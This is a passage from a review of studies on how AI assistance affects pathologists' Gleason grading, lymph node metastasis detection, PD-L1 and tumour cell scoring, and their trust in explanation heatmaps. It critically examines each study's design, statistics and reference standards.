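Bulten and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of AI assistance in grading tumours. The 14 readers, 11 certified pathologists and three residents, came from 12 laboratories in eight countries. Each reader saw the display from the prostate example, without the confidence value. Red outlines marked any pattern 5. The readers had no training with the tool and could use it as they liked.

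The readers graded 160 biopsies with AI assistance, and the main comparison used the 100 that they had already graded without it. Twenty of these were benign biopsies that an expert had picked to include conditions that imitate cancer, such as atrophy and inflammation. The other 80 were split equally among the five grade groups. A second experiment used 87 biopsies from an outside laboratory. The table gives the median reader's quadratically weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the consensus of three specialists on the main set and with the panel of international experts on the outside set.

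| Biopsies | Readers | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, 100 | 14 | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| Outside set, 87 | 12 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.748 |

Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.019 and p = 0.003). The assisted group also did better than the AI alone. On the main set the margin was only 0.018, and the paper does not test its significance, but nine of the 14 readers outscored the AI with its help, compared with four without it. A reader who copied every AI grade would have matched the AI's score of 0.854, so those nine must have kept some of their own judgments where the AI was wrong. On the outside set, nine of the 12 readers scored below the AI when unassisted, and ten scored above it when assisted.

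The two rows are not directly comparable. Bulten and colleagues point out that the outside cases were harder, came from another scanner, and had been graded by the experts from photographs rather than whole slides. Another difference is that all 87 outside cases contained tumour. Benign biopsies raise kappa because they are usually easy to agree on and widen the range of grades, which increases the disagreement expected by chance. The effect was large in Ji and colleagues' study, where the AI's kappa with the reference pathologist fell from 0.86 in both patient groups to 0.71 and 0.68 when they counted only malignant cores.

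The readers who gained most on the main set had less than 15 years' experience or had started below the AI. Nine of the ten who started below it improved, while none of the four who started above it did, although no reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013. Some of this pattern would appear even without AI, because readers who score unusually low or high on one set of slides will probably score closer to their usual level next time. This is less likely to explain the link with experience, since years in practice don't depend on the first score. But on the outside set, all but one of the readers improved, with no clear effect of experience. The two readers who had dropped out were both residents, which left fewer inexperienced readers to compare. The study is therefore only weak evidence that less experienced pathologists benefit most.

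### General pathologists and a crossover design

Nagpal and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study with 20 general pathologists and 240 biopsies. This design avoids the practice effect that may explain part of the gain Bulten and colleagues found. The reference standard was the majority opinion of specialists in urological pathology.

AI assistance raised pathologists' agreement with the specialists from 69.7% to 75.3%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). This is a net gain of about 270 agreements across the 4,800 readings in each condition. For biopsies in grade group 1, where too high a grade could lead to unnecessary treatment, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. Secondary analyses also found better tumour detection, shorter reviews, higher reader confidence and closer agreement among the pathologists.

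This is the better evidence that the tool itself made a difference. But the gain was moderate, and a quarter of the assisted readings still differed from the specialists' grade. The percentages also give every disagreement the same weight, so they can't be compared with Bulten and colleagues' kappas to decide which tool helped more.

### An overlay with less detail

A model that classifies every pixel can produce a far more detailed overlay than a pathologist needs. In *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, Huo, Ong and colleagues (2024) simplified their model's overlay after pathologists gave feedback on it. The team concluded that the full output could confuse pathologists and slow their decisions.

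Five pathologists from China and Singapore then graded slides in three phases, first with a microscope, then with whole-slide images on a screen, and finally with whole-slide images plus AI. The AI display consisted of the simplified overlay, Gleason scores and tumour percentages. The average time per slide was 148 seconds with the microscope, 147 on the screen and 84 with AI. Most of the saving came from three of the five pathologists, whose times fell by 41% to 58%. No phase used the original, more detailed overlay, so the test doesn't measure how much the simplification contributed.

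To measure accuracy, Huo and colleagues compared the five pathologists' grades with those of four senior pathologists one at a time, instead of merging the seniors' grades into a consensus. Average agreement with two of the seniors was highest in the AI phase. With the other two, agreement was not consistently highest in the AI phase, though the differences were small. Huo and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that AI improved accuracy, but that conclusion depends on which seniors were right. A tool can bring its users closer to one expert's grading habits but not another's, which a consensus standard would have hidden.

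### Specialists in two Dutch hospitals

The most recent of these studies followed routine cases. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) covers 130 consecutive cases of suspected prostate cancer, which two Dutch hospitals assessed between January and June 2025. Consecutive cases matter because nobody could choose slides that suited the tool. The cases comprised 283 biopsy entries, or about two per case, and each entry went through three steps:

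1. One of three specialists in urological pathology assessed it without AI.
2. The Paige Prostate Suite, a commercial product, analysed it.
3. The pathologist assessed it with the AI's help.

Eloy, Asaturova and colleagues (2025), a Portuguese-led team, use the same company's tool. Their paper, *Clinical advantages in providing artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, describes the tool as able to detect and grade cancer, measure its length and highlight growth around nerves.

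| Comparison of the unassisted and assisted assessments | Entries |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion on whether tumour was present | 279 of 283 |
| Different grade group | 30 of 182 with tumour |
| – changed by one group | 24 of 30 |
| – changed by two groups | 6 of 30 |
| – moved between groups 1 and 2 | 11 of 30 |

The grade group therefore changed in 16.5% of the 182 entries with tumour. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 23%, and this range should be slightly wider because entries from the same man are not independent. Even 12% is substantial for specialists, who might be expected to need less help than the general pathologists in Nagpal and colleagues' study. Detection hardly changed, and all four differences involved grade group 1 tumours, which typically need no active treatment.

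The 11 entries that moved between grade groups 1 and 2 are about 6% of those with tumour. These changes matter because they can affect a man's eligibility for active surveillance. But if another of his biopsies already contains a higher grade, a move from group 1 to group 2 may not change his treatment.

### A changed grade is not always a better grade

The Dutch study used the unassisted assessment as its reference standard, so the first grade was correct by definition. Any change would count as a departure from the standard, whether the AI had correctly drawn attention to pattern 4 glands that the pathologist had overlooked or had led the pathologist to mistakenly upgrade well-formed glands that were cut at an angle. The published figures therefore don't show how many of the 11 moves between groups 1 and 2 were corrections and how many were new errors.

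The 16.5% therefore measures how often grades changed, not how accurate they were. AI assistance may make patient management more accurate, as the paper concludes, but the study's design cannot support that conclusion.

Some of the 30 changes could have come from the second look rather than from the AI. Pathologists sometimes grade the same biopsy differently on two occasions, and the study had no step in which they looked again without AI. Grading first without AI could also have made changes less common, since a pathologist who has just settled on a grade may be reluctant to abandon it. A laboratory that displays the AI's grade from the start might see a different rate. As in Browning and colleagues' study, the pathologists knew that AI output would follow, which could have affected how they made the first assessment.

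The specialists' confidence in their grading rose from "confident" to "high confidence". Whether this increase was justified depends on how independent the AI's errors are of the pathologists' errors. Suppose a biopsy is either grade group 1 or grade group 2, and the pathologist and the AI are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. They are then right in 84% of the cases where they agree (49 ÷ 58), so agreement is a good reason for more confidence. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 70% of the time when they agree. In practice, their errors probably overlap in part, because developers train these tools on pathologists' diagnoses. To test whether the increase was justified, a study would have to check whether confidence rose more for correct grades than for incorrect ones.

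### Moving toward the same AI

Closer agreement among pathologists is a common argument for AI assistance. Agreement matters because a man's treatment should not depend on who reads his biopsy, but it can also rise when the grades become less accurate. Suppose four pathologists grade a biopsy that belongs in grade group 1, and two report group 1 while two report group 2. If the AI then proposes group 2 and all four accept it, they all agree on the wrong grade.

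A little algebra shows how general this is. Let r₁ and r₂ be two readers' grades and A the AI's grade, and suppose that both readers move a fraction w of the way towards A. The new difference between them is:

[(1 − w)r₁ + wA] − [(1 − w)r₂ + wA] = (1 − w)(r₁ − r₂)

If two pathologists each move their grades the same fraction of the way toward the AI's grade, the difference between them shrinks by that fraction, whether the AI is right or wrong. Quadratic kappa uses squared differences, so if both move 30% of the way, the disagreement it measures falls to 0.7² = 0.49, or about half, of its former size.

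In Bulten and colleagues' main experiment, the median kappa between pairs of readers rose from 0.737 to 0.859. Disagreement relative to chance, which is 1 minus kappa, fell from 0.263 to 0.141, a drop of 46%. Under the simple model above, readers who moved 27% of the way towards the AI would produce this entire drop, so modest deference to the AI could account for all of the extra consistency. The model is crude, since real grades are whole numbers and the chance term may change.

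Agreement with the reference standard is better evidence than agreement among the readers, because the three specialists set the standard independently of the panel's grades. Disagreement with the standard also fell by 36%, from 0.201 to 0.128. The readers moved closer to one another than to the standard, but their grades on these slides mostly moved toward it.

Even this evidence has a weakness, because the AI's training biopsies and the main test set came from the same hospital. If pathologists there tend to read borderline glands as pattern 4, both the AI and the reference standard might reflect that tendency, and readers who followed the AI would appear to improve. The external test set partly addresses this problem, since experts from many countries set its reference standard and the gain was smaller but still significant.

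An AI tool's grading tendencies become important once many pathologists use it. In Ji and colleagues' validation, the model tended to grade group 1 cores as group 1 or group 2. Pathologists who deferred to such a tool might agree more with each other about these cores, but they might also place more men in group 2. Eloy and colleagues question whether closer agreement is a real benefit when different AI tools do not always assign the same grades. If two hospitals used different tools, grading could become more consistent within each hospital but differ more between them.

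### What an independent panel could settle

The simplest way to judge the Dutch changes would be to have other specialists grade the biopsies without seeing the AI output or either of the earlier grades. The protocol for the Swedish biopsies in Ji and colleagues' study, *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, describes a similar panel of three genitourinary pathologists who worked without the original clinical information or pathology findings.

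Such a panel should also receive some entries whose grades did not change, because the pathologist and the AI can make the same mistake. If the panel chose either the first or the second grade for each of the 30 changed entries, it would need to prefer the assisted grade in at least 21 to reach p < 0.05 on a simple sign test. For the 11 moves between groups 1 and 2, it would need to do so in at least ten. The study is therefore large enough to detect a strong tendency towards better grades but could easily miss a weak one.

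Some biopsies would still have no agreed grade. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* examined the same 87 outside cases that Bulten and colleagues used. At least two thirds of the 23 experts chose the same grade in 51 cases, but not in the other 36. For those 36, another AI system gave the experts' most common grade 22 times, a lower one six times and a higher one eight times. None of the 14 differing grades is clearly an error, because the experts themselves were divided, and a panel can show only that such a grade is defensible, not that it is correct.

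Disagreement among the experts also limits how much improvement a study can detect. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.819. The readers in Bulten and colleagues' study agreed with the experts at 0.733 without AI and 0.786 with it, which closed roughly three fifths of the gap to 0.819. Once readers agree with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another, a higher kappa no longer clearly means better grading.

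### The removed prostate and the patient's outcome

After a prostate is removed, pathologists can compare its grade with the biopsy's. Eloy and colleagues did this for 25 patients whose biopsies had been read without AI and 30 later patients whose biopsies had been read with Paige Prostate. The biopsy's Gleason score matched the main tumour's in 60% of cases read without AI and 73.3% of those read with it.

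These percentages are 15 of 25 patients and 22 of 30, and chance could easily produce the difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.4). The most striking improvement, from 11% to 38% for biopsies with a score of 6, is a change from one match in nine patients to three in eight. A match on the total score can also hide an important error, because 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 both make 7 but belong to different grade groups. AI assistance did not improve the match for the higher grade groups or for the percentage of pattern 4.

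The two groups in the comparison also came from different periods, so changes in biopsy technique or in the choice of patients for surgery could explain a difference. The comparison leaves out men who went on surveillance, for whom the boundary between grade groups 1 and 2 matters most. In addition, a needle samples only part of a tumour, so a pathologist may grade the tissue on the slide perfectly and still fail to match the grade of the whole prostate because the needle missed the pattern 4 area.

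Checking grades against whether patients later develop metastases avoids the need for an expert opinion. Oliveira, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Pathologist and Artificial Intelligence-based Grading for Prediction of Metastatic Outcomes*, compared AI and pathologist grades for 777 men after surgery. They used the C-index, which is roughly the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the man with the worse grade develops metastases sooner. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI and the pathologists both scored 0.77.

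This supports the claim that AI grades reflect the disease itself and not just pathologists' habits. The two sets of grades may still differ, because two graders can disagree about many patients yet rank them equally well overall. The study tested the AI alone, on slides from removed prostates, so it did not test whether seeing AI output helps pathologists predict metastasis.

Testing whether AI assistance makes biopsy grades better predictors of patient outcomes would take many patients and years of follow-up. If AI changes one grade in six, the other five add nothing to the comparison. Treatment can also distort the results. If AI correctly moves a man from grade group 1 to grade group 2 and he then has surgery that prevents a metastasis, his good outcome would make the higher grade look too high. Researchers could avoid this problem by regrading old biopsies with and without AI, because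 the new grades could not have affected the treatment those men received.

### The overlay and the grade arrive together

None of these studies isolated the effect of the overlay. Bulten and colleagues' readers received the outlines, percentages, Gleason score and grade group together, and Huo and colleagues' readers also received scores and percentages with their overlay. Nagpal and colleagues and the Dutch study each compared reading with a whole tool to reading without it. In every case, the gain or the change might have been the same if readers had seen only a grade group, such as "grade group 2", without the overlay.

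Readers in the study by Bulten and colleagues rated the overlay as the most useful part of the display and the grade group as the least useful. These ratings are a reason to test overlays, but they do not measure the overlays' effect, because readers may not know what influenced them. The researchers suggest that readers rated the grade group low because it follows directly from the Gleason score, which the form already showed.

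A direct test of the overlay would give pathologists the same AI grades on the same biopsies, with the overlay in half of the readings and without it in the other half. Showing the overlay without the AI grade would be a poor comparison, because a pathologist can estimate the grade from the proportions of yellow, orange and red. The experiment would also have to be large. If the overlay accounted for 2 of the 5.6 percentage points that Nagpal and colleagues found, its effect would be smaller than their study's margin of error, about 2.4 points with 20 pathologists and 240 biopsies.

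## AI assistance in metastasis detection and other tasks

The hard part of checking a lymph node is finding the tumour, whereas grading a prostate biopsy takes judgment about tissue already in view. A deposit less than a millimetre wide may lie anywhere on several slides, and about two thirds of sentinel nodes, the first nodes to drain a breast tumour, contain no metastasis. Once an outline marks the right spot, a pathologist can usually recognise the tumour cells by zooming in, and immunohistochemistry can settle most doubtful cases. The pathologist therefore avoids a search when the mark is correct and loses only a moment when it is false.

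### LYNA's outlines

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, tested this kind of help at Google. Their tool, LYNA (LYmph Node Assistant), estimates how likely each small tile is to contain tumour, then turns the heatmap into outlines, cyan for high confidence and green for moderate confidence. The outlines sit 32 micrometres outside the predicted edge so that they don't hide the border between tumour and normal tissue. The team allowed green outlines only up to a total of three outlines per slide, so a slide with three or more cyan outlines showed no green ones. False alarms usually scored lower than real metastases on the same slide, so the limit mostly removed distractions.

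Six pathologists, none of them a breast specialist, read 70 slides with and without LYNA in a randomised crossover design, with at least four weeks between reads. Three other pathologists had set the reference standard using H&E and immunohistochemistry. The study did not score the readers on its eight slides of isolated tumour cells.

| Slides | Wrong readings without LYNA | Wrong readings with LYNA | Time without | Time with |
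|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 micrometastases | 19 of 114 | 10 of 114 | 117 s | 61 s |
| 19 macrometastases | 4 of 114 | 6 of 114 | 39 s | 34 s |
| 24 without tumour | 1 of 144 | 0 of 144 | 137 s | 111 s |

With AI assistance, sensitivity for micrometastases rose from 83% to 91% (p = 0.02), a gain of nine more correct readings, and review time on these slides fell by almost half. The AI outlined areas on eight of the 24 tumour-free slides, including an area of dead fat outlined in cyan, but none of these false marks led to a wrong diagnosis.

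Pathologists sometimes misclassified slides even when LYNA had marked tumour correctly. LYNA partly outlined one macrometastasis in green, yet all six pathologists called the slide negative when they read it with LYNA's assistance. Steiner and colleagues conclude that assistance had no clear effect on this slide, although two of the six had found the tumour when they read without LYNA. Another slide had more than 200 scattered tumour cells, which made it a micrometastasis by count even though no single deposit was large enough. LYNA highlighted some of the cells, but nobody gave the right category with or without assistance. The outlines showed where to look, but the category depended on a cell count that the reference pathologists had made with immunohistochemistry.

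In an earlier pilot, the team displayed the full heatmap in a window beside the slide, which did not save as much time. The pilot was a separate experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the form of a display can matter as well as the AI's answer. LYNA marked at least one region on every slide with a metastasis, so the study could not test what pathologists do when the AI misses one.

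### Newer reader studies

Later studies found similar or larger gains. In *Artificial intelligence helps pathologists increase diagnostic accuracy and efficiency* (2024), three pathologists read 167 sentinel node slides with and without a tool from Paige, which also designed the study. Sensitivity rose significantly for two of the three, from 74.5% to 93.5%, and the average time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds.

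*Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues, 2026) covered lymph nodes from breast, bowel, lung and skin cancer. Four pathologists read 105 slides, first alone and then with LYDIA, a commercial tool that displays suspicious regions as a heatmap. Their sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, and their specificity from 89.2% to 92.5%. The published percentages correspond to 30 extra detections in 300 readings of slides with tumour. Eighteen of the 30 were isolated tumour cells, for which sensitivity rose from 40% to 70%. Such cells usually leave a patient node-negative, so the effect on treatment would be smaller than the effect on sensitivity.

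This study is weaker evidence than the LYNA study because the unassisted read always came first and both reads took place within four weeks. Several of the researchers work for DeepPath, which sells LYDIA.

Pathologists miss some metastases in routine work. *Artificial intelligence-based pathological model for pan-cancer lymph node metastasis detection* (2026) tested the PanCAM model on slides from 17 Chinese hospitals. In the prospective part, among 1,389 patients, the model identified 21 with metastases that pathologists had missed. The study compared the model with pathologists and did not test in how many of these 21 patients pathologists would have recognised the metastases with the model's help.

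### CONFIDENT-B: sentinel nodes in routine care

Readers in these experiments had to decide from H&E slides alone, whereas a hospital pathologist can order more stains. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) tested AI assistance with additional stains available, at University Medical Center Utrecht. Their trial, CONFIDENT-B, included 190 consecutive sentinel node specimens. The laboratory switched every two weeks between reading with and without a commercial app from Visiopharm. In both periods, it added immunohistochemistry whenever a pathologist saw no tumour on H&E.

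The app draws red, orange and yellow outlines where the network's softmax output exceeds 95%, 80% and 50%, respectively. In its instructions, Visiopharm warns users not to interpret these values as confidence in the traditional sense. The warning is sensible because such outputs are often poorly calibrated.

The main outcome was the share of metastases that pathologists found only with immunohistochemistry.

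| Type of metastasis | Needed immunohistochemistry without AI | Needed it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 7 of 7 | 8 of 11 |
| Micrometastases | 7 of 14 | 2 of 10 |
| Macrometastases | 1 of 13 | 0 of 4 |
| All | 15 of 34 | 10 of 25 |

The overall shares were almost the same, 44% without AI and 40% with it, but the AI group happened to contain few macrometastases, which are easy to see on H&E. If both groups had had the trial's overall mix of sizes, the shares would have been about 53% and 30%. The team's adjustment for size gave a relative risk of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). The significant result therefore depends on a statistical correction in a trial with only 59 metastases. For micrometastases alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

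This outcome is also narrower than "immunohistochemistry use" suggests, because it excludes specimens without any tumour. The protocol required staining those in both groups, and they accounted for most of the stains. When they are included, the protocol called for immunohistochemistry in about 85% of the specimens read with AI and 79% of the others. The share was higher with AI because that group had more tumour-free nodes. The trial is evidence that AI helps pathologists recognise metastases on H&E, but the laboratory did not stain a smaller share of specimens in the AI group.

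To save more, van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose omitting immunohistochemistry when an AI-assisted pathologist finds no tumour, except in patients who had drug treatment before surgery, for whom even isolated tumour cells can affect further treatment. In support, they note that the app marked 23 of the 24 micrometastases and that surgical burning had made the other one invisible on H&E. But even with the burned one excluded, finding all 23 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. The pathologists' results matter more, and with AI they recognised eight of ten micrometastases before immunohistochemistry. They missed the burned one and another that the app had outlined in yellow and orange.

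The number of marks may explain this, because pathologists may not check all of them carefully even if each one is easy to check. They had an average of 7.1 yellow, 1.7 orange and 1.7 red outlines to review per slide, or nearly 100 for a typical specimen of nine slides. Most surrounded harmless structures such as blood vessels and nerves. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Sentinel Lymph Node Metastasis Detection in Cervical Cancer* (2024), an algorithm developed for breast and bowel cancer found every micrometastasis and macrometastasis present on the H&E slides, but produced a median of 128 marks per case.

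### Fewer stains for prostate biopsies

The second Utrecht trial, CONFIDENT-P, applied the same idea to finding prostate cancer. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, included 82 patients, 64 of whom had cancer. The relative risk of using immunohistochemistry per detected cancer was 0.55 by patient and 0.41 by slide, both statistically significant. Reading time did not differ significantly.

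Part of this saving probably came from the protocol. Pathologists without AI read H&E and immunohistochemistry together, while those with AI read H&E first, then ordered immunohistochemistry for every slide that looked benign and for others as needed. Pathologists without AI would also have avoided some stains if they had ordered them this way. A fairer test of the AI would use the same ordering rule in both groups, as CONFIDENT-B did.

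Browning and colleagues compared cases before and after three English hospitals introduced Paige Prostate. After adjustment for the mix of diagnoses, the odds that a case needed immunohistochemistry fell by 50%, 57% and 67% at the three sites. The share of cases needing the stain would fall by less. For example, if 60% of cases had needed it beforehand, halving the odds would reduce the share to 43%. However, only one of the eight pathologists surveyed thought that the AI might reduce requests for the stain, and six were neutral.

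Using fewer stains is an improvement only if the diagnoses stay correct. The Utrecht trials guarded against missed tumours by staining everything that looked negative. Browning and colleagues had neither this rule nor an independent panel, so their figures can't distinguish justified from false reassurance.

### When the answer is a percentage

Some tasks require a quantity instead of a location. The tumour cell fraction is the share of cells in a region that are tumour cells, and laboratories use it to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

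In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023) asked 69 pathologists at a Swiss slide seminar to estimate the fraction of tumour cells in ten regions of bowel cancer. The pathologists then repeated the estimates with the AI's percentage shown beside an overlay that coloured tumour and non-tumour cells differently. Experts had counted the cells by hand, so the study measured accuracy as well as agreement. With the AI's help, the standard deviation of the estimates from the manual counts fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Agreement among the pathologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.93. The improvement persisted when the AI's percentage was slightly wrong.

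The pathologists may have checked the coloured cells and corrected their estimates, or they may have just moved their estimates towards the AI's percentage, an effect known as anchoring. If that percentage had matched the manual count exactly, moving 41% of the way towards it would have produced the whole reduction in error, even for a pathologist who ignored the coloured cells. The study had no group that saw only the percentage, so it can't separate these two explanations. It also didn't have pathologists repeat their estimates without AI, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

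Checking a percentage through its overlay is harder than it appears. Even if a pathologist inspects 50 coloured cells and finds no mistakes, as many as 6% of all the cells could still have the wrong colour. If those errors all shifted the percentage in the same direction, it would be off by six points, about the same as the error remaining in the assisted estimates. By contrast, a pathologist can establish that a lymph node contains tumour by confirming a single deposit.

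### PD-L1 through an augmented-reality microscope

PD-L1 is a protein that helps to predict whether a patient will benefit from checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release the immune system to attack a tumour. Pathologists colour it with an antibody and, in stomach and oesophageal cancer, calculate the combined positive score:

score = 100 × (PD-L1-positive tumour cells + PD-L1-positive immune cells) ÷ all living tumour cells

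A score of 5 or more is one cut-off for treatment. In *Augmented reality microscopy to bridge trust between AI and pathologists*, Badve, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gathered 11 pathologists around one microscope with many eyepieces. The pathologists scored one difficult region from each of 35 biopsies, by eye on the first day and with AI on the second. The AI coloured positive tumour cells red, negative tumour cells yellow and positive immune cells purple in the microscope's view.

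All 11 pathologists agreed on which side of the cut-off a case fell in 43% of cases on the first day and 69% on the second. Agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 77% to 91%. The study measured only agreement, because no reference standard for the correct score exists. As with Gleason grades, the scores could have converged on an incorrect AI output.

By the median score, 15 of the 35 cases were positive on the first day and 26 on the second. This is a rise of 31 percentage points, or 73% more positive cases, though Badve and colleagues call it a 31% increase. Because more cases were scored positive, it matters whether the new scores are accurate. Badve and colleagues suggest that pathologists may be missing positive cases when they score by eye. That could well be true, since people are poor at estimating large numbers of cells, but the AI could also be counting too many.

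The average counts show where the change came from:

| Cells per region | By eye | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tumour cells | 362 | 906 |
| Positive tumour cells | 11 | 17 |
| Positive immune cells | 24 | 118 |
| Score calculated from these averages | 9.5 | 14.6 |

The score rose because the count of positive immune cells grew almost fivefold. Higher tumour cell counts alone would have lowered it, because they enlarge the denominator. All the pathologists agreed that PD-L1 on non-tumour cells is difficult to evaluate, so the extra positive results came mainly from the part of the overlay they were least able to check. Some of the researchers worked for Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells a checkpoint inhibitor.

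High agreement among pathologists does not show that they are right either. In *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* (2025), pathologists scoring lung cancer agreed very well with one another but less well than expected with two commercial algorithms. This difference could have come from a bias the pathologists shared or from errors by the algorithms.

### What makes an overlay checkable

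Pathologists can check an overlay most easily if it marks a countable object, follows a visible boundary, or can be tested with an independent stain. Overlays for metastasis detection often meet all three conditions. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* (2022), a paper about the Utrecht programme, makes a related distinction between tumour detection, where immunohistochemistry can serve as a reference standard, and grading or scoring percentages of cells, where routine practice has no such standard.

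| Task | What the pathologist can check on the slide | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node metastasis | Whether the marked cells are tumour | Cytokeratin stain |
| Tumour cell fraction | Whether each coloured cell is tumour | Manual count, rarely practical |
| PD-L1 score | Cell type and staining, often disputed | None for the score itself |
| Gleason grade | Outline and shape of each gland | None for the pattern |
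| Mutation predicted from H&E | No feature that confirms it | Genetic test |

Even the cytokeratin stain is an imperfect check, because the laboratory usually applies it to a neighbouring slice of tissue. In the cervical cancer study, two micrometastases appeared only on the deeper slices used for immunohistochemistry, so neither the algorithm nor a pathologist could have found them on the H&E slides.

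Countable objects make an AI's score easier to check only if pathologists agree on what to count. In *Comparing deep learning and pathologist quantification of cell-level PD-L1 expression* (2024), the kappa for agreement on lung cancer scores was only 0.535 among pathologists and 0.494 between pathologists and the AI. Pathologists who zoom in on a cell may still disagree about whether a faint brown edge counts as positive. The tumour cell fraction is easier to check because it requires only one decision per cell, whether it is tumour.

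AI output is harder to check in Gleason grading than in metastasis detection. A pathologist can see whether an orange outline follows a gland's boundary, but no stain can confirm the gland's pattern the way cytokeratin can confirm a metastasis. The pathologists in Browning and colleagues' survey seem to have noticed the difference. All eight were comfortable reviewing the AI's output in general, but only five found its Gleason output easy to interpret, and three were concerned that it might influence their own grading.

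Predictions of molecular status are the hardest for a pathologist to check. If a model predicts a TP53 mutation from an H&E slide and highlights a group of tumour cells, the pathologist can confirm that they are tumour cells but can't see the mutation. A molecular test can show whether the prediction is correct, but not whether the highlighted tissue was the reason for it. Once the test result is available, the patient no longer needs the prediction.

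Pathologists can sometimes use other tissue to check a prediction that they can't confirm on the slide it was made from. *DeepLNM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the primary tumour's slide, a CT scan and clinical text to predict whether bowel cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Nothing on the primary tumour's slide can confirm the prediction, but the lymph node slides can. When junior pathologists read those slides with the model's help, their accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.3%, although the model itself was right in only 87% of cases in internal testing. A model less accurate than its users can still help if a high score prompts them to search the nodes again, because they can then base the diagnosis on the tumour they find there.

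## The explainability paradox: trust in explanations and accuracy in diagnosis

A pathologist can use a stain to confirm a metastasis that the AI has marked, but she has to decide how far to trust the AI's Gleason grade or predicted mutation. Developers offer explanations partly to earn that trust. The explainability paradox is the claim that explanations can increase pathologists' trust without helping them judge the AI's output, and may mislead them.

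### Seven explanations of a Ki-67 count

*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) is a study of how people who work in pathology respond to different kinds of explanation. The AI in the study counted cells containing Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Laboratories use immunohistochemistry to measure the percentage of tumour nuclei that contain Ki-67, which indicates how fast the tumour is growing. The 25 respondents were 12 consultants, six researchers, four trainees and three technicians, according to Masaryk University's lecture slides *Explainable AI*.

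The questionnaire had seven examples, covering five kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What it displayed |
|---|---|
| Saliency map (two versions) | The pixels that mattered most, for one cell or for all positive cells in a region |
| Concept attribution | The features that contributed most to positive calls |
| Prototypes | Typical positive and negative cells |
| Counterfactuals (two versions) | Artificial cells that change step by step, with the model's call for each |
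| Trust scores | Cells with low model confidence, for review |

Respondents rated how intelligible, informative and valuable they found each example. Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, a catalogue page for the study's software, notes that the researchers generated a Grad-CAM heatmap with real software but mocked up the counterfactuals. Some ratings therefore reflect how much people liked the idea of an explanation, not how well a working version would perform. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the result by saying that pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that match how they make diagnoses.

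Evans and colleagues describe their findings as dilemmas for developers and propose principles for safer design. Eight of the nine researchers also worked on the 2023 review by Plass and colleagues, which cites the study to warn that an ambiguous explanation can feed confirmation bias. Suppose a heatmap is bright along the edge of a nucleus that the AI has classified as positive. A pathologist who agrees may assume that the AI detected a brown rim. If the AI had classified the same nucleus as negative, she might assume that it had detected a pale rim. The heatmap fits both interpretations, so it can make the AI's answer seem better supported without giving her any way to test it.

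In a looser version of the paradox, explanations raise trust without improving diagnosis. The questionnaire could not test this because it collected opinions of the explanations and did not measure the accuracy of respondents' Ki-67 counts.

### Fifteen pathologists and five heatmaps

In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions about Gleason grading. All 15 pathologists at University Hospital Augsburg took part, nine of whom had five years' experience or less. The AI gave a Gleason pattern to each tile, a square of tissue 0.256 mm wide. The screen had four linked views of the slide: one plain, one with the AI's patterns in colour, and two with heatmaps. A bar chart showed the AI's certainty.

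The pathologists compared five kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ highlight broad areas. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and basic saliency maps mark fine details and often look like scattered dots. Each pathologist assessed one to five slides, which gave 44 evaluations in total.

Grad-CAM++ came first in 65.9% of the rankings. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored 3.95 for marking the regions of interest, while basic saliency maps scored 3.30. Grad-CAM++ scored 3.89 for being transparent and understandable, while guided backpropagation scored 3.14. In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologist agreed that explanations were helpful, and in 27 that they made the AI more trustworthy.

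The figure of 27 out of 44 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 44 answers came from 15 people, some of whom answered up to five times. Even if all 44 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under half to about three quarters. The pathologists also never used the AI without explanations, so the figure reflects their opinion of how the heatmaps affected trust, not a measured change in trust.

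Manz and colleagues did not measure grading performance either. They chose ten slides on which the AI was generally accurate, which makes sense for comparing displays. But trust in the AI was therefore mostly justified, so they could not determine whether the same heatmaps would also raise trust in a wrong grade. They recommend further work on whether explanations help pathologists detect misclassifications.

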